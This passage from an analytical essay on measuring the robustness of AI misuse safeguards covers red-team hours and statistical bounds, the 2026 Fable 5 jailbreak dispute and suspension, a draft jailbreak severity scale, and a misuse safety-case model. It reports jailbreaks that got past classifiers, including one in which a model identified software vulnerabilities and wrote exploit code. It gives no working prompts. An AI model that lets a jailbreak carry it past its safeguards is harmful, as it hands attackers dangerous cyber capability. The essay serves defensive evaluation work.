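Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, but no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Four such jailbreaks had succeeded against the last-generation system, after an average of 27 hours, and one had succeeded against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

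The new system uses much less compute. If the previous generation still added 23 percent to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1 percent. The refusal rate improved less than the often-quoted fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent suggests, because the researchers' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 percent. Both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

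The improvement in robustness is the least certain. The production system may be the hardest of the four to break, but one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to show it. At the last generation's rate, that many attempts would have found about 3.7 such vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12 percent. At the two-stage cascade's rate, that chance would be 48 percent. These calculations treat every attempt as independent, but one person may make thousands of similar attempts, so the evidence is even weaker than they suggest.

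### What 1,736 hours can support

If the hazard rate is constant, the sample-size rule for failure-free tests also applies to hours of testing. The red team found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, which supports, at 95 percent confidence, a rate below 3/1,736 per hour, or an average effort of at least 579 hours per jailbreak. It found one high-risk vulnerability, so the lower limit on average effort for that category is about 366 hours.

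At an average of 579 hours per success, an attacker who gave up after 50 hours would have about an 8 percent chance of succeeding. But 20 people working eight hours a day would together spend 579 hours in less than four days, and a public service may attract far more people than that.

The bound also applies only to attackers like the ones Anthropic recruited, working under the same conditions. The bounty for the two-stage cascade produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but expert red-teamers outside the program found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. More hours from the bounty participants would have narrowed the confidence interval but would not have shown how a more capable group would do.

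The size of a bounty also affects who takes part. The ASL-3 bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000, and Anthropic calculated that the top payment came to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. That is generous pay for a security researcher, but it does not indicate how much a criminal group or a hostile government would spend.

Some conditions made the red team's work easier than a real attacker's. In the public challenge, participants received scores for their answers, and on one question they needed at least 40 rounds of scoring. Someone who wants a dangerous recipe and lacks the expertise to judge it would not get this feedback. Other conditions have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues estimated hours from request logs, which do not record time spent thinking or practicing on another model. An attacker can do both before sending the first request.

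Finally, the tested system changes. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited attacks on classifiers the company had not yet deployed. In its ASL-3 report, the company warned that the classifiers in its earlier studies were larger than those it put into production. It also expected jailbreakers to develop better techniques as classifiers became common. A bound on attacker effort therefore needs a date, a version number and a description of the red team.

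### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Two models went off the market in June 2026 because of a dispute over a single bypass. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

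Anthropic had deliberately set these classifiers to also block many harmless requests. With this "safety margin", a slightly successful jailbreak may only unlock harmless requests, and an attacker has to get much further past the boundary to reach the dangerous ones. The margin was larger than in any earlier launch, and users complained about it.

Before launch, Anthropic, outside organizations and the US and UK governments spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Someone claimed a bypass almost immediately after launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. An effort-to-breach figure could not be established because there was no agreed definition of a breach.

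The US government acted on a different finding. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

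In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it would comply but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not cause the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that applying that standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It suspected that no developer could currently prevent every jailbreak. It had aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect and shut down those that succeeded. For that purpose, it had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

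Anthropic reported that it later tested the behavior on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the outcome, and the government's letter had not given specific details of its concern, but the company did review the evidence with both the government and Amazon.

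The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal, with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

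The 99 percent is the block rate for one technique that the developers already knew and had trained the classifier to recognize. It does not establish high diagnostic coverage, because it doesn't measure how the classifier would do against a different technique. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging than the old one did.

#### A draft scale for jailbreak severity

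The government and the company had disagreed about how serious the finding was, and the industry had no common scale for severity. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four dimensions and adds up the scores.

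| Dimension | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large gain in speed for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

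If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak can be combined with another, but they may not lower it.

Safety engineering rates a hazard's severity separately from its probability. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, for example, bases severity on the deaths, injuries, damage or cost that an accident would cause. The CJS scale adds both kinds of information together. Capability gain and breadth concern what an attacker could do, while the other two dimensions concern how soon someone might do it. A powerful jailbreak that only a few specialists can use could therefore get the same total as a weaker one that anybody can copy, although the two call for different responses.

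The scale also measures severity relative to the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By contrast, the damage from a ruptured pressure vessel does not depend on how many others have ruptured before.

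This relative measure is sensible for deciding which bypass to fix first. It is less suited to limiting total risk, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. If several companies release models with similar weaknesses, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what an attacker could get from the others, so each jailbreak could receive a low score. Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding implies a capability gain of zero, so the finding that led the government to withdraw the model would be rated as merely informational on Anthropic's own scale.

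#### Restrictions since July

Fable 5 was still restricted after its return. Anthropic said in a later update, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic planned to give vetted users access.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. No particular incident prompted that delay, according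 to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The release pause made classifier performance a condition for selling a model, much as a plant may not start up until its trip passes a test. Amodei's quoted explanation gives no miss rate or amount of attacker effort, so outsiders cannot tell from it how far below the standard the classifiers were.

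### Response as a repair rate

Repair time matters for a guardrail as it does for the pressure trip, but the operator has to discover a bypass before patching it. The exposure from each bypass lasts for the time to detect it plus the time to patch it.

Effort to breach gives the other half of the calculation. Dividing the hours that attackers spend in a year by the average hours per bypass gives the number of bypasses a year, and hence

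days of exposure per year = (attacker hours per year / hours per bypass) × (days to detect + days to patch)

Attackers who together spend 100 hours a week, or 5,200 a year, would find about nine bypasses a year if each took an average of 579 hours, the lower limit from Anthropic's red-teaming. The other inputs in the table are invented.

| Case | Days to detect | Days to patch | Days of exposure per year | Share of the year with a gap open |
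|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | 5 | 171 | 37% |
| Faster patching | 14 | 1 | 135 | 31% |
| Faster detection | 2 | 5 | 63 | 16% |
| Twice the effort per bypass | 14 | 5 | 86 | 21% |

The figures in the last column are lower than 171 out of 365 would suggest because some gaps overlap. They are based on the assumption that bypasses arrive at random, at a constant average rate. In this example, an operator who can already patch in five days gains much more from detecting bypasses sooner than from patching faster.

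According to Anthropic's ASL-3 report, adjusting the classifiers often takes one to ten days, while an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require new defenses and take weeks to months to fix. To detect bypasses, the company runs slower and more powerful classifiers on stored conversations, pays people to report them, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. After the June dispute, it announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock and promised to begin deploying mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

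Detection times are difficult to measure fairly. An operator can average them only over the bypasses it has found, which are probably the easier ones to notice. If attackers keep a technique secret for a year, it will be missing from the average until someone discovers it. Operators can partly correct for this by having red-teamers use new bypasses without warning the monitoring staff. Anthropic planned a similar test with its bounty participants, to see how well its monitoring classifiers identify people who get past the defenses.

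Replacing a failed transmitter restores the trip to its earlier condition, but patching a classifier may stop only the reported technique and leave close variants open, so the next bypass may take far less than 579 hours to find. False blocks can also accumulate over repeated patches, as the new Fable 5 classifier suggests.

The fastest repair is to shut off access. Fable 5's suspension ended any exposure to the Amazon technique on the day of the order, three days after launch, and no one had to understand the flaw to do it. In functional safety terms, the service failed closed. But every user lost the model for 19 days, including those who were using it to defend their own systems.

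### From effort and response time to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine these measurements. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is safe enough. The example is a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause such harm means more than two weeks of work. The developer claims that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm a year.

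The evidence comes in several steps.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each person completes against the time spent evading the safeguards.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to open a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this time to the first team's results.
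4. The developer estimates how the extra time changes the number of people who persist long enough to succeed.

The last step uses what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after working for a time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to work. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

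Safeguards enter the model as a delay. If a novice would need r requests, at a rate of Q a day, and evading the safeguards for all of them takes a time E(r), then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

so the novice reaches the same chance of success, only later.

In an invented example, novices make 20 attempts a year. With an unguarded assistant, a novice has a 10 percent chance of success after 60 days and 120 requests, and no chance before then. If 40 percent of novices would persist for 60 days, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.8 a year. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per request, the work takes 120 days instead of 60. If only 10 percent of novices would persist that long, expected successes fall to 0.2 a year. If 0.1 successes a year would have happened without any assistant, the safeguards have reduced the risk added by the assistant from 0.7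 successes a year to 0.1.

#### Why a response in a month might be fast enough

A published universal jailbreak would remove most of the delay, and the added risk in the example would climb back toward 0.7. The rise would not be immediate, because a novice who starts on the day of publication still has 60 days of work ahead. Those 60 days are the misuse counterpart of the process safety time.

Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. With their example settings, three months pass before the risk exceeds the limit. The developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying a problem, so the margin appears comfortable.

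However, the month begins only when the developer identifies the problem, so with a three-month lag the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working for as long as the assistant is in service, and give it months for individual searches and money to buy jailbreaks on black markets. In their example, the developer also retrains the model and its classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours.

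The full argument depends on several claims besides the arithmetic. The red-teamers must be more competent on average than the novices, have at least as many resources, and be paid enough to make a real effort. The tested safeguards must be no stronger than the deployed ones, and the assistant must behave in tests as it does in service. The developer must keep the safeguards in place and respond on time.

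#### Objections to the argument

The numbers for attempts, damage and persistence are mostly expert judgments. Anthropic declined to set a numerical target in its ASL-3 report because it saw no solid statistics to base one on. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model has highly uncertain inputs and some false assumptions, but they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Their model is useful for comparisons, such as whether faster detection would reduce risk more than a stronger classifier. It is much weaker support for a claim that risk is below a particular limit, since a tenfold error in the number of attempts changes the risk estimate tenfold. Cautious values for every input avoid false reassurance, but Clymer and colleagues warn that they can produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

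The model also holds the number of attempts fixed. A widely reported jailbreak might encourage people who would never have tried otherwise, so the risk could exceed the limit sooner than in the simulation. The argument covers only novices, so the developer has to show separately that the assistant does not significantly increase the danger from well-funded groups. These groups may need less help from the assistant, but they can spend thousands of hours on a bypass.

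The promise to restrict access is another weak point, because keeping it may require a company to withdraw its main product when a model predicts harm that nobody has yet seen. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 within hours, but under a legal order that it publicly opposed. Its November release pause is better evidence that a developer will accept a commercial loss voluntarily, although holding back an unreleased model is easier than withdrawing one that customers depend on.

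The argument is weakest where a few answers are enough to cause harm. If an attacker needs only one afternoon with a jailbroken model, even a response within a day comes too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. Anthropic acknowledges that its ASL-3 safeguards offer less protection when an attacker needs only a little guidance. For the weapons that concern it most, it thinks attackers are more likely to need weeks of repeated questions, but it is not certain, because a novice might obtain a complete plan in one session and carry it out without further help. For threats that need only a few answers, the only protection left is the effort needed to find the first bypass.
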